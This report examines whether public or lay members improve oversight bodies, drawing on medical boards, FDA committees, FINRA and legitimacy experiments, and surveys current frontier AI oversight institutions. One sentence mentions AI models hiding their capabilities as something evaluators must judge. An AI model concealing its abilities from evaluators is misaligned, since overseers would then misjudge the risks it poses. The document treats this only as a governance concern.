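People who have served on medical boards describe a larger benefit from public members than the statistics show. Joseph Leming, a former president of Virginia's board, told the *Journal of Medical Regulation* about cases such as a doctor who kept half of his patients' painkillers for himself. The physicians on the board at first saw a mistake that had done limited harm, because the patients had received some medication, but the public members were appalled at the betrayal of trust. Leming was impressed enough to lobby for more public seats,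 and in 2001 Virginia increased them from two of 17 to four of 18.

A woman in Colorado complained to the medical board about her care during a miscarriage. The physicians on the board concluded that the treatment had been medically correct, but the public members pointed out that the doctor had shown little understanding of her distress. The board did not discipline the doctor but sent a detailed, confidential letter of concern. Law and Hansen's penalty counts would not include such a letter, so public members may change decisions in ways their study could not detect.

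Public members can also contribute professional skills. One owned an accounting software company and found that, in fraud cases, physicians deferred to people with business experience. Another, a minister, was "totally lost" at first and took an eight-week course in medical terminology. The chair of Connecticut's board, a pathologist, noted that physicians also need outside help in specialties other than their own.

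These accounts come from people whom a journal for medical regulators chose to interview, and they leave out members who stayed silent or resigned. *Public Members* includes a warning, though, from Thea Graves Pellman, a public member in New York, about what she called "suborning of the public member". She said that after joining the board, new members start to think like the professionals, and some soon become afraid to criticise people they will be having lunch with.

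### Patients and consumers on drug committees

The FDA asks advisory committees of outside experts whether it should approve certain drugs. A typical committee also has one consumer representative, who speaks for the general public, and one patient representative, who has experience of the disease. Few of these representatives have direct financial ties to drug companies, but many belong to advocacy groups that do.

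Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 committee meetings held between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, at least one patient or consumer representative was active in a group that received money from drug companies that year. At 11%, the group's donors included the company whose drug the committee was reviewing. The representatives often did not disclose their links to these groups at the meeting.

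The true rates are probably higher, because Kanter and Mankowitz assumed that a group had no drug company donors if they could not identify any. But only 39 people filled the consumer role at 224 meetings, so a few regulars could account for much of the total. A financial tie also does not prove bias, since a patients' group may want a drug approved because its members are dying, regardless of who funds it.

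Industry funding of patient groups exposes a weakness in Ayres and Braithwaite's plan, which relied on rival groups to replace one that a company had won over. Replacing one group with another may not help if both have the same donors. Surveys cited by Kanter and Mankowitz found that 68% of patient advocacy organisations, and 83% of the largest, received money from drug, device or biotechnology companies.

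Opening meetings to everyone has not solved the problem of regulatory capture. Mass General Brigham's *Positive Experiences, Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory Meetings* describes a study of 1,481 statements by public speakers at committee meetings. Of the speakers, 82% supported approval and 43% disclosed a conflict of interest, typically money from a drug manufacturer to them or their organisation.

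Researchers know much less about how patient and consumer representatives vote. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers 2010 to 2021, did not separate their votes from the experts'. The representatives' votes could matter, since at least 60% of committee votes are not unanimous. However, the FDA does not have to follow the committees' advice, and when it departed from that advice, it was more likely than its advisers to favour approval.

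*Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* found that voters who were neither physicians nor biostatisticians had nearly 2.5 times physicians' odds of voting against approval. These voters were mostly other kinds of specialist, because consumer representatives on device panels cannot vote. The result suggests that adding disciplines can make a panel more sceptical, but it is not evidence about lay members.

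The evidence on financial conflicts of interest is better. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members from 1997 to 2011. Members with a financial interest only in the company seeking approval had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in its favour as members with no financial ties. If members without ties supported the company half the time, those with an interest in it would support it about 60% of the time. Companies may choose to work with experts who already like their products, so the financial ties may not have caused the whole difference. Either way, a committee that excluded these members would probably be less favourable to the company.

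### FINRA's public governors

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the model for a proposed AI oversight body, is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. Public governors hold 11 of the 22 seats on FINRA's board, a far larger share than public members hold on most medical boards. Industry governors hold ten seats, and the chief executive holds one.

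At FINRA, a "public" governor is someone who has no material business relationship with a brokerage firm or a self-regulatory organisation, though they may have had one in the past. The current public governors include a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler, a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley, and two former directors of the SEC's trading division. Few, if any, are lay members in this report's sense. They can probably follow a technical argument about trading rules better than a randomly chosen investor, but some are likely to share the industry's outlook.

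Brokerage firms elect seven of the industry governors. The board appoints all the other governors, including the public ones, from names proposed by its own nominating committee, so no outside body chooses the people meant to represent the public. In 2026 the board re-elected Scott Curtis, an industry governor and the chief operating officer of Raymond James Financial, as its chair.

The main criticism of the public governors comes from *FINRA Governance Review*, a 2017 report by Stoltmann and Edwards. Its publisher, an association of lawyers who represent investors in disputes with brokers, had an interest in the subject. According to InvestmentNews' *PIABA accuses Finra of conflicts of interest*, the report identified Wall Street ties for one former and five then-current public governors, including a co-chief executive of the hedge fund Bridgewater. At the time, 13 of the 24 governors were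 public, but the board has since lost its public majority.

Research on the industry FINRA regulates suggests that FINRA's record is mixed. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. Seven percent had a record of misconduct, and these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. About half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of the advisers who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year. FINRA could presumably have barred more of them. But it also published the records that made the study possible, which investors can search before choosing a broker.

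These findings do not show what difference the public governors made. A useful comparison would need a similar regulator with a different board, but FINRA is the only organisation of its kind for most US brokers.

### Better safeguards than extra seats

More investigators and funding probably do more to prevent capture than another public member. Both studies that compared the same medical boards over time found that larger boards took more disciplinary action, and Law and Hansen found the same for boards with more staff. Disciplinary action is an imperfect measure of capture, but staff are likely to help because they can collect evidence that the profession has not supplied.

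In 2002 California was one of only three states where public members made up more than a third of the medical board. A decade later, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that 0.1% of the doctors practising in southern California had written prescriptions linked to 17% of the area's deaths from prescription drugs. The board investigated complaints about particular patients but generally did not look for wider patterns. After legislators threatened to dissolve it, the board promised to fill 14.5 vacant posts and train investigators to search the state's prescription database.

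Pressure from elected politicians seems to matter elsewhere too. Lillvis and McGrath estimate that when one party controlled a state's legislature and governorship, a typical leftward shift in the legislature led an average-sized board to impose about 22 more penalties a year, and that a rightward shift had the opposite effect. Outside pressure can therefore strengthen or weaken enforcement, depending on who is in power.

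There is also more evidence for conflict-of-interest rules than for headcounts. The FDA results suggest that the rules should cover donations to a member's organisation as well as payments to the member. Past employment matters too. Britain's fertility regulator bars anyone who has ever been a doctor from serving as chair, whereas FINRA's chair can be a current brokerage executive. A ban as strict as Britain's excludes people with useful knowledge, so a body that adopts one needs independent specialists on its staff or as advisers.

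An outside body could also choose the public members, and the law could let them commission an investigation or publish a dissent. Nobody has tested these powers separately, but they address weaknesses that additional votes do not fix. To prevent vacancies, a state could bar a board from making decisions unless a public member is present. The governor would then have to fill the seat, and the profession would have a reason to want it filled.

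## Whether mixed membership makes decisions more accepted

Public members might make people more willing to accept a medical board's decisions, even if they don't make the board tougher on doctors. In this section, legitimacy means people's belief that a body has the right to decide. Researchers can study this belief with experiments, which they can seldom do for accuracy or capture. They describe a decision to many people, vary who supposedly made it, and compare the answers.

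The results are easy to misread because people may be reacting to who sits on the body, to whether they like its decision, or simply to the news that ordinary citizens took part.

### Women on the deciding body

*All Male Panels Erode Citizens' Perceptions of Democratic Legitimacy* (Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo, 2018) reports an experiment with a representative sample of Americans. Respondents read an invented news story about an eight-member state legislative committee, either all male or half female, that raised or lowered the penalties for sexual harassment. They thought the process fairer and trusted the institution more when half the members were women, whichever way the committee decided. The result was the same when the story was about the mistreatment of farm animals. But the number of women changed respondents' opinion of the decision itself only when the committee lowered the penalties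 for harassment.

The same researchers later measured the effect in 12 democracies, with more than 17,000 respondents, in *Electoral Gender Quotas and Democratic Legitimacy* (2025). Respondents read about a local council that always decided to require training for certain employees. When the training was about sexual harassment, people who read about a council of four women and four men rated the decision 0.30 standard deviations higher, and the process 0.85 standard deviations higher, than people who read about a council of eight men. If ratings follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.30 moves an average respondent to about the 62nd percentile, and a rise of 0.85 to about the 80th.

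The larger figure probably overstates what would happen outside a survey. One of the three questions behind it asked respondents to think about the council's gender composition and then say how fair the process was. Most people who read about a council's decision in a newspaper get no such prompt, although campaigners sometimes provide one.

Some respondents instead read that the council's members had been elected under a rule requiring parties to run equal numbers of men and women. The rule reduced the gain for the process only slightly, from 0.85 to 0.74, so reserving places for a group may do little to reduce acceptance of a body. But the members were all elected politicians, and nothing in the story suggested that some knew more about the subject than others. The experiments therefore tested representativeness without making respondents weigh it against expertise.

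### An assembly added to parliament

Germann (2025), in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, asked 1,308 residents of Ireland whether they supported a proposal to pay every adult €200 a week. Respondents then read that parliament had decided against their wishes. Some read that parliament had decided alone, and others that a citizens' assembly had first recommended the same decision. Because the decision went against every respondent's wishes, liking the outcome could not explain any difference between the groups.

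The table shows how much higher or lower people rated the process when an assembly took part than when parliament decided alone. A difference of 0.17 is about 0.6 of a standard deviation.

| Assembly described to respondents | Fairness of the process | Willingness to accept the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Closely mirrors the population | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| 5 points too many graduates | +0.09 | +0.05 |
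| 5 points too many people who disagree with the respondent | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| 20 points too many graduates | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| 20 points too many people who disagree with the respondent | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The top row shows the effect of involving an assembly at all, and the differences between the rows show the effect of its composition. An imbalance of five percentage points roughly halved the gain in perceived fairness. A 20-point excess of members on the other side of the argument eliminated the gain. Graduates did not seem to mind an excess of graduates any less than other people did.

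Small imbalances are hard to avoid. If half of a country supports a policy and a simple lottery fills 100 seats, the share of supporters will be off by five points or more in over a third of draws. Organisers can correct this by balancing the members' opinions, as they did for the British climate assembly. But few people see the figures that Germann gave to respondents. Ireland's assembly of 2016–18 had too many educated and middle-class members, and the Irish media hardly discussed this imbalance.

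An assembly also cannot increase acceptance among people who have never heard of it. *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) cites a survey in which about two-thirds of Irish voters had heard of the 2016–18 assembly, but Ireland's assemblies are unusually prominent. If an assembly raised acceptance by 0.6 standard deviations among people who knew about it, and only a third of the public did, the average gain across the public would be 0.2 standard deviations.

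People can hear about such a body and still not trust it. Már and Gastil, in *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?*, studied panels of citizens in three US states and found that respondents were, on average, unsure about the panels or inclined to distrust them. Trust was higher among people of colour, poorer people and the young.

### Experts against a jury of users

When people choose between experts and lay members, they may prefer the experts. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed 93 American Facebook users decisions to remove or keep disputed posts. Each participant saw four decisions, each attributed to a different source: a panel of experts, a jury of users, an algorithm and a paid contractor. The experts scored 1.7 points higher than the jury on a legitimacy scale spanning 20 points, although the researchers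 had expected the jury to score higher. When participants chose the process they trusted most, 41% picked the experts and 28% the jury.

Agreement with the decision mattered more than who had made it. A one-step increase in measured agreement added 1.9 points, more than the gap between the experts and the jury. A body that often makes unpopular decisions may therefore gain little acceptance from changing its members.

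Whether a post is too hateful to publish is largely a value question, so one might have expected the jury to do well. But the sample was small, came from an online job site, and was more educated than the American public. Participants read only short descriptions of each process. The experiment gives reason to doubt that lay members always make a body more acceptable, but it is weak evidence about how people would react to a panel on AI safety.

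### The Dutch climate assembly

People might trust experts more if citizens had chosen them. The Dutch climate assembly, which met from January to September 2025, let its members decide as far as possible what information they received and which experts they invited. In *The Experts the People Want*, Jacobs, Sipma and Praprotnik used a survey experiment to test whether knowing about this arrangement would make people trust the experts' information more. They told a random half of the respondents about it, and told the other half only that experts had informed the members. The conference abstract reports no results.

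If letting citizen members choose the experts raises trust, other organisers could easily do the same, but the higher trust would not show that citizens choose better experts than organisers do. A finding of no effect would be hard to interpret, because the comparison group was not told who chose the experts and some respondents may have assumed that the members did. Adding a group that is told the organisers chose the experts would solve this problem.

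In a companion experiment, reported in *Representativeness of Deliberative Mini-Publics and Perceived Legitimacy*, Sipma and Jacobs tell people how closely the same assembly matched the Dutch population. Some learn about its members' sex, age, education and region, and others about their opinions on climate change. The paper's abstract gives no results either, but the study could show whether Germann's findings about an invented assembly hold for a real one.

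### Who should govern AI

The largest recent experiment on governing AI compared governments with technology companies as regulators. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. Respondents saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, and chose one from each pair. Each proposal favoured safety or innovation, gave authority to governments or technology companies, and applied nationally or internationally.

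Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it favoured safety over innovation, but only about three points more likely if it gave authority to governments rather than companies. The preference for government came from respondents in China, Germany, the UK and the US. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.

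In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs cared less about putting safety first than other people did. A panel of professionals might therefore accept more risk than the public would, even if it got all the facts right. However, Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask whether experts or lay people should sit on a regulator.

Older polling suggests that people judge knowledge and trustworthiness separately. *Lost in Translation* (2025) cites a 2024 survey by the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a research centre at the University of Toronto, in which people preferred AI developers to regulate AI. Yet only 21% trusted technology companies to regulate themselves. These answers are compatible if respondents think that developers understand AI best but need outside oversight.

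### How representation can backfire

A government that consults citizens and then ignores their advice may lose the goodwill it hoped to gain. Germann, Marien and Muradova tested this with 1,309 Irish citizens. They used the same €200 proposal, and the decision again went against every respondent's wishes. When the final decision followed the assembly's advice, respondents rated the process 0.96 points fairer on a 0-to-10 scale than when there was no assembly. When parliament or a referendum overruled the assembly, the gain fell to 0.45 points, and respondents were no more willing to accept the decision than when there was no assembly.

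In that experiment, ignoring the assembly removed most of its benefit but did no harm. Germann cites another experiment in which ignoring the assembly left people with a worse opinion of the process than if there had been no assembly. This risk may be greatest among people who distrust politicians, because all of the assembly's benefit in the Irish experiment came from them.

People can also disagree about whether a government has ignored an assembly. According to a 2021 count cited by Germann and colleagues, the French government rejected 53% of its climate assembly's measures and weakened or otherwise changed another 37%. Research cited by Demski and colleagues found that only 22% had been dropped or were awaiting action. A government would leave less room for this dispute if it promised in advance to answer each recommendation and said how it would count the results.

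Token seats are another risk. The experiments on gender compared all-male councils with councils that were half female, so they do not show that one public member on a board of 12 would reassure people. A seat that stays empty, like many of those in Wisconsin, might even do harm if people found out, because the state had promised them a voice.

A body that looks representative may also have members chosen by the industry it oversees. FINRA's board, for example, appoints its own public governors. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a platform's influence over an expert panel's membership may limit the panel's independence, but they did not vary who had chosen the panel. Their participants may have trusted the experts partly because nobody mentioned who had chosen them. That trust could disappear quickly after a news report about the appointments.

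### When trust is undeserved

When researchers hold the decision constant, a better decision cannot explain any extra acceptance. The published version of the American experiment, *All Male Panels?* (2019), even finds that women's equal presence legitimises decisions that go against women's interests. A government or company could exploit this to reduce protest by appointing a balanced panel and steering it to the decision it already wanted.

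It can still be reasonable to judge a body by its members. Most people cannot check a technical decision, and a mixed panel may be more likely to have considered how the decision affects them. But a panel's membership is a much better guide to its judgment on value questions than on factual ones. The members' sex, age and home region say very little about whether they correctly judged an AI model's ability to hide what it can do.

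A body's past accuracy is a better guide on factual questions, but people can use it only if the body publishes it. Researchers could test whether people care about it by asking them to choose between a panel that mirrors the population and was right in seven of its last ten cases, and a panel of specialists that was right in nine. If most people still preferred the first panel, its popularity would be a poor sign of how well it protected them.

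### A right to a say

Some people would give the public a place on oversight bodies even if it improved neither accuracy nor trust. They argue that these bodies decide which risks other people must live with, and that those people have a right to take part. Citizens can vote without passing an economics exam, and on this view, people whose jobs or safety depend on an AI system should likewise have a say in how much danger is acceptable without having to understand the system's design.

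Opponents reply that people exposed to harm are entitled above all to competent protection. In the earlier example of a mixed panel, giving four lay members equal votes with five experts led to 46 more mistakes in every 1,000 decisions. Almost none of the people harmed by those mistakes would have sat on the panel, so they would be harmed so that others could have a say. By analogy, a patient's right to refuse an operation does not entitle the patient's neighbours to help perform it.

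This reply is convincing when the panel is voting on a factual question, but weaker when it is deciding how much risk to accept, because the experts' extra accuracy does not help there. To protect people competently, a panel also has to know what they want protection from. It could measure a hiring system's error rate perfectly and still overlook the kind of error that applicants mind most.

The right to a say may not require lay seats, though, since people already elect the governments that create regulators. A lottery for 100 seats in a country with 50 million adults gives each adult a one in 500,000 chance of a seat. Germann and colleagues point out that nobody can hold the people chosen to account as voters can hold politicians. A referendum gives everyone a vote, and in their experiment it raised perceived fairness by about 1.5 points, more than an assembly did even when its advice was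 followed. But a country cannot hold a referendum on every new AI model, and a general election covers so many issues that voters can hardly use it to express a view on one technology.

If exposure to harm gives people a right to take part in AI oversight, people in other countries have that right too. An AI model released in California can injure someone in Nairobi, who cannot vote in American elections or be selected for an American panel. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK preferred international regulation of AI to national regulation. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

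## Who oversees frontier AI today

Some of the bodies that oversee frontier AI advise governments on the science, some write standards, some test models, and a few can make decisions that a developer has to follow. If a company trained a model that could break into bank networks, the UN's scientific panel might describe the danger in its next annual report. A standards organisation could specify how to test for this ability, and a government institute could run the test. The company could still release the model unless its own board or a regulator stopped it.

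### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to assess the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for its 40 places. The panel had about 65 applicants per place, while the IPCC's current assessment had fewer than six nominees per place. The figures are not quite comparable, because anyone could apply to the UN panel, whereas governments and observer organisations screen the IPCC's nominees.

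The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, chose the panel's 40 members for their expertise in AI and related fields, while also balancing disciplines, regions and gender. The panel has 19 women and 21 men, and no country has more than two members. IISD, a sustainable development think tank, lists members from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. So only four of the 40 come from the US and China, where most frontier developers have their headquarters. This may make the panel more independent of those companies, but fewer members may know how the companies work.

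The General Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Having US scientists among the members did not secure the US government's support, as was also the case with the IPCC.

The members' backgrounds fall into three broad groups: core technical AI research; applied AI, safety and infrastructure; and policy, ethics and social effects. Balaraman Ravindran, for example, heads a department of data science and AI in Madras, while Sonia Livingstone studies media literacy and digital rights at the London School of Economics. Minkara adds that members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. They elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel is multidisciplinary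 and geographically broad, but it has no lay members.

Panel members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose financial, professional and personal interests. The UN does not review or approve their findings. Governments therefore cannot weaken the conclusions line by line, as they can with IPCC summaries, but they also have less reason to regard them as their own. The panel analyses existing research and can consult outside experts, but it has no mandate to test models and no regulatory power.

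The panel first met on 3 March and released a preliminary report on 1 July, so its members had about four months to cover seven subjects, from AI science to child safety. The UN had planned to present a first annual report in July, but the first comprehensive one is due in 2027. According to the press release (United Nations, 2026), the panel's central problem is that by the time the evidence about a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. Bengio said that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

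Supporters praised the report's independence and reach more than its technical quality. Guterres called it "independent science, drawn from every region". Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said it documented how AI could widen inequality. But Guterres chose the panel's members and Gill coordinates its secretariat, so neither is an outside judge. The United States objected mainly that the UN was exceeding its role, which has no bearing on the report's accuracy. A better test would be to have specialists who did not work on the report check a sample of its factual claims.

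### The International AI Safety Report and the EU's advisers

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the writers control the text. The report covers only general-purpose AI and its risks, so its writers can treat technical questions in more depth than a panel that also has to cover farming and education.

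The overlap in leadership makes having two assessments less valuable. If both conclude that a safety method works, a minister may take the second as confirmation of the first. But their authors will have read much of the same research, under the same chair, and could easily make the same error. Such overlaps arise because Bengio, who is among the most cited scientists in the field, is an obvious choice for either post.

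The EU separates independent experts from interested parties. Under the AI Act, the European Commission selects up to 60 people for a scientific panel based on their technical or scientific expertise, and they must be independent of AI developers. The Commission also appoints an advisory forum, which must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. Its members include companies, small businesses, academics and civil society groups. Several official bodies have permanent seats, including the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC.

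The scientific panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, an unusual power for an advisory body. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model, and require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also appoint panel members to do the evaluation, which would give them access that the UN's experts lack. The advisory forum can give opinions but cannot issue an alert, so a trade union with evidence of a danger would have to persuade the scientists or the Commission to act on it.

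This arrangement protects the panel from developers' influence, but it does less to protect the EU from problems the panel itself may overlook. The Commission chooses the members of both bodies and decides whether to act on an alert.

### Government testing institutes

Two government institutes, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), employ specialists to test frontier models. Developers have agreed to give them access, so their staff can investigate questions that outside scientists usually cannot, such as whether an unreleased model helps with a cyberattack.

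Neither institute can forbid a release. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in October 2026, says the institute wants to help the industry develop good practice, which could later inform formal standards, and is "not seeking to mandate requirements". The institute has spent three years testing and researching frontier models, often in partnership with the companies that make them.

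Because developers grant access voluntarily, an institute that publishes a damaging result may worry that the developer will be less helpful next time. This is a familiar problem for regulators that depend on industry for information, although nobody has shown that either institute has softened a finding for this reason. A legal right of access would remove the dependence, but adding lay members would not.

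The institute also points out that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model. Testing shortly before release can miss these risks. By then, a company may already have used the model for weeks to write code or help train its successor, and an institute that sees only the finished model would learn little about what happened in those weeks.

### Evaluators from outside government

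Private organisations also test frontier models. The nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of such organisations. In December 2025 the forum published a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, on 18 September 2026 it published an open letter calling on all frontier AI companies to embed independent evaluators. More than 200 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed the letter.

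An embedded evaluator would work inside the company and could see development as it happened, which might help with the timing problem. Developers had been calling for more outside scrutiny, and the letter set out minimum conditions for making it credible. But only the companies could grant the access the signatories requested. A general promise to admit evaluators would still let the company decide whom to admit, what to show them and whether they could publish a finding it disliked.

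Some signatories work for organisations that might do the evaluating, so they have an interest in the outcome. They may also be exposed to capture. Dan Hendrycks, who signed a public statement against Anthropic in November 2026, wrote that numerous safety groups had privately agreed with it but felt unable to sign "without risking relationships or future funding" (quoted in Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). Hendrycks is a critic of Anthropic and did not name the groups, so this is weak evidence. Still, evaluators who share funders, friends and former employers with a developer's staff are in much the same position as the financial regulators Kwak described.

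Groups that favour broader participation have mostly campaigned separately. In *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, Pielemeier (2026) compared the evaluators' letter with three other open letters on AI published between July and October. One, on human rights, had 84 signatories, mainly academics, civil society organisations and technical experts from the global south. Another, on principles for evaluation, came from researchers at two American think tanks and had 141 signatories. Employees of frontier AI companies signed the third. The signatories of all four letters supported independent oversight, but relatively few people signed more than one. Pielemeier, who directs an organisation that helped lead the human rights project, sees the lack of overlap as a failure of coordination.

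### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create their own standards body. The plan began as a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an organisation modelled on FINRA, the private regulator of US brokers. Hassabis argued that industry would probably have to provide most of the funding, because testing the largest models requires expensive computing and highly paid staff (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

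The plan no longer includes federal oversight, an important part of the FINRA model. The companies first wanted a federally overseen body, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. Gold (2026) reported in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had advised President Trump against the idea. By late September, the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

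A Chinese summary of that report, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives the most detail. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, set standards for how companies carry out their existing voluntary promises, and certify auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself. Some thought CAISI lacked the resources to do all the testing needed, but they had not settled how to divide the work.

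The working group had discussed several people for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser:

- Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist and White House adviser on AI
- Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser
- Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state
- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and investor
- Beth Barnes, who runs METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models
- Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher

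Nobody had formally approached some of the candidates, and others may no longer have been under consideration. Rice, a former secretary of state, is neither an AI specialist nor an ordinary member of the public. The published accounts of the plan mention no seats for public members. Stan (2026) noted in late September, in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, that the authority's enforcement powers were unclear.

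The authority could also treat competitors unfairly, because it would write the tests that decide which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, were not expected to be in the first round, but could face the standards later if their models became capable enough. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere competes with them and would gain from lighter rules, but the worry is reasonable. North Carolina's dentists also gave safety as a reason for keeping others out of teeth whitening. A majority of independent governors might restrain such behaviour if someone other than the three companies chose them.

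### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has given a small outside group, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to appoint directors to its board, and the trust's appointees now make up a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. They have included the heads of a global health charity and a national security think tank. The trust is therefore multidisciplinary, and its power does not depend on the company taking its advice.

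The trustees' power is indirect, though, because they decide who sits on the board while the directors and executives run the company. Trustees who thought a model too dangerous to release would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the model might be released before they could do either. They also need enough technical knowledge, or good enough advisers, to recognise when the directors have made a mistake.

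*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, July 2026) calls Anthropic's trust "genuinely innovative" but criticises its secrecy. The trust's governing agreement is not public, trustees serve for only one year at a time, and shareholders keep poorly understood powers to override its decisions. Those powers became more important when Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market that November, because many of the new owners bought shares to make money.

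### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the longest-running example of a technology company submitting some of its decisions to outsiders. Meta launched it in 2019 to review disputes over what people post on its platforms. Its members include Kenji Yoshino, a professor of constitutional law, and Ronaldo Lemos, a lawyer who helped write Brazil's internet bill of rights. Other members have included journalists, human rights advocates and a former Danish prime minister. The Board reports in *Working in Partnership* that its members have lived in close to 30 countries and speak more than 30 languages.

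When the Board decides that a particular post should stay up or come down, Meta has to comply. The Board's wider recommendations, such as how to change a rule, are not binding. By July 2026 it had made more than 200 decisions and 300 recommendations, and it estimated that Meta had adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. This record may be weaker than it looks, because the Board made the estimate itself and adopting part of a recommendation can mean very little.

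Members of Meta's Oversight Board depend on the company for information about how its platforms work. In 2021 the Board complained that Meta had not been fully forthcoming about a system that gave prominent users special treatment. Meta is also the only funder of the trust that pays for the Board, according to Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*. The trust makes it harder for Meta to punish an unwelcome decision, but the company can still decide whether to provide more money when the trust runs out.

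Critics have long thought the Board's remit is too narrow. In July 2020, before the Board had decided a case, civil rights, environmental and other groups urged its American members to resign unless they gained the power to act quickly on voter suppression and climate denial (Accountable Tech, *Advocacy Groups Release Open Letter Urging Facebook Oversight Board Members*, 2020). A body that rules on individual posts has little control over the recommendation system that determines how many people see them.

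Yoshino and Lemos draw three main lessons for AI. Overseers should be independent of the company and come from many regions and cultures. They should apply standards the company cannot change when convenient, such as international human rights law. They should also publish their decisions and reasons, along with the company's responses. As minimum safeguards, Yoshino and Lemos recommend funding the company cannot withdraw, fixed and staggered terms, and removal only for good cause. Anthropic's trust, with its one-year terms and unpublished agreement, falls short of several of these recommendations.

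Suzanne Nossel, another member, used the same experience to assess what AI oversight would require. The title of her September essay, *Tying Tech to the Mast* (Nossel, 2026), alludes to Ulysses, who had his crew bind him so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. A company can similarly accept a constraint before competition or a large contract tempts it. According to Yoshino and Lemos, Nossel has also criticised the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote to guide its model Claude for having no enforcement mechanism and not recognising users' rights.

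These lessons about funding, terms and published reasons would suit almost any oversight body, but the Board's membership is harder to copy. Lawyers and journalists from many countries can help decide whether Meta should remove an offensive post, because that is largely a value question. A panel of human rights lawyers would have to rely on somebody else's tests to judge whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, which is a factual question. Yoshino and Lemos accept that the technical questions differ, but think the problem of restraining a powerful private company is the same. The timing also differs, because Meta can restore a post that it wrongly removed, but a company cannot recall an open model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

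The Board has an interest in spreading its model, since its members would be natural candidates to oversee any AI company that adopted it. In *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, it urged other platforms to accept independent oversight. In July 2026, when the Board published findings on whether AI models restrict free expression, *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (Bell, 2026) described it as trying to extend its influence beyond Meta. Yoshino promoted the idea in August on a podcast, *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026). On 1 October the Board addressed AI companies in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026). According to a Chinese news bulletin, *Meta 监督委员会致 AI 企业公开信称* (新浪财经, 2026), the letter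 said that any oversight body needs a diverse membership and independence from the companies it oversees.

### The bodies compared

| Body | Main task | Members | Who chooses them | Access to models | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Scientific advice | 40 experts in several fields | Secretary-General and General Assembly | No special access | None |
| International AI Safety Report | Scientific advice | Over 100 experts | Chair; governments nominate advisers | No special access | None |
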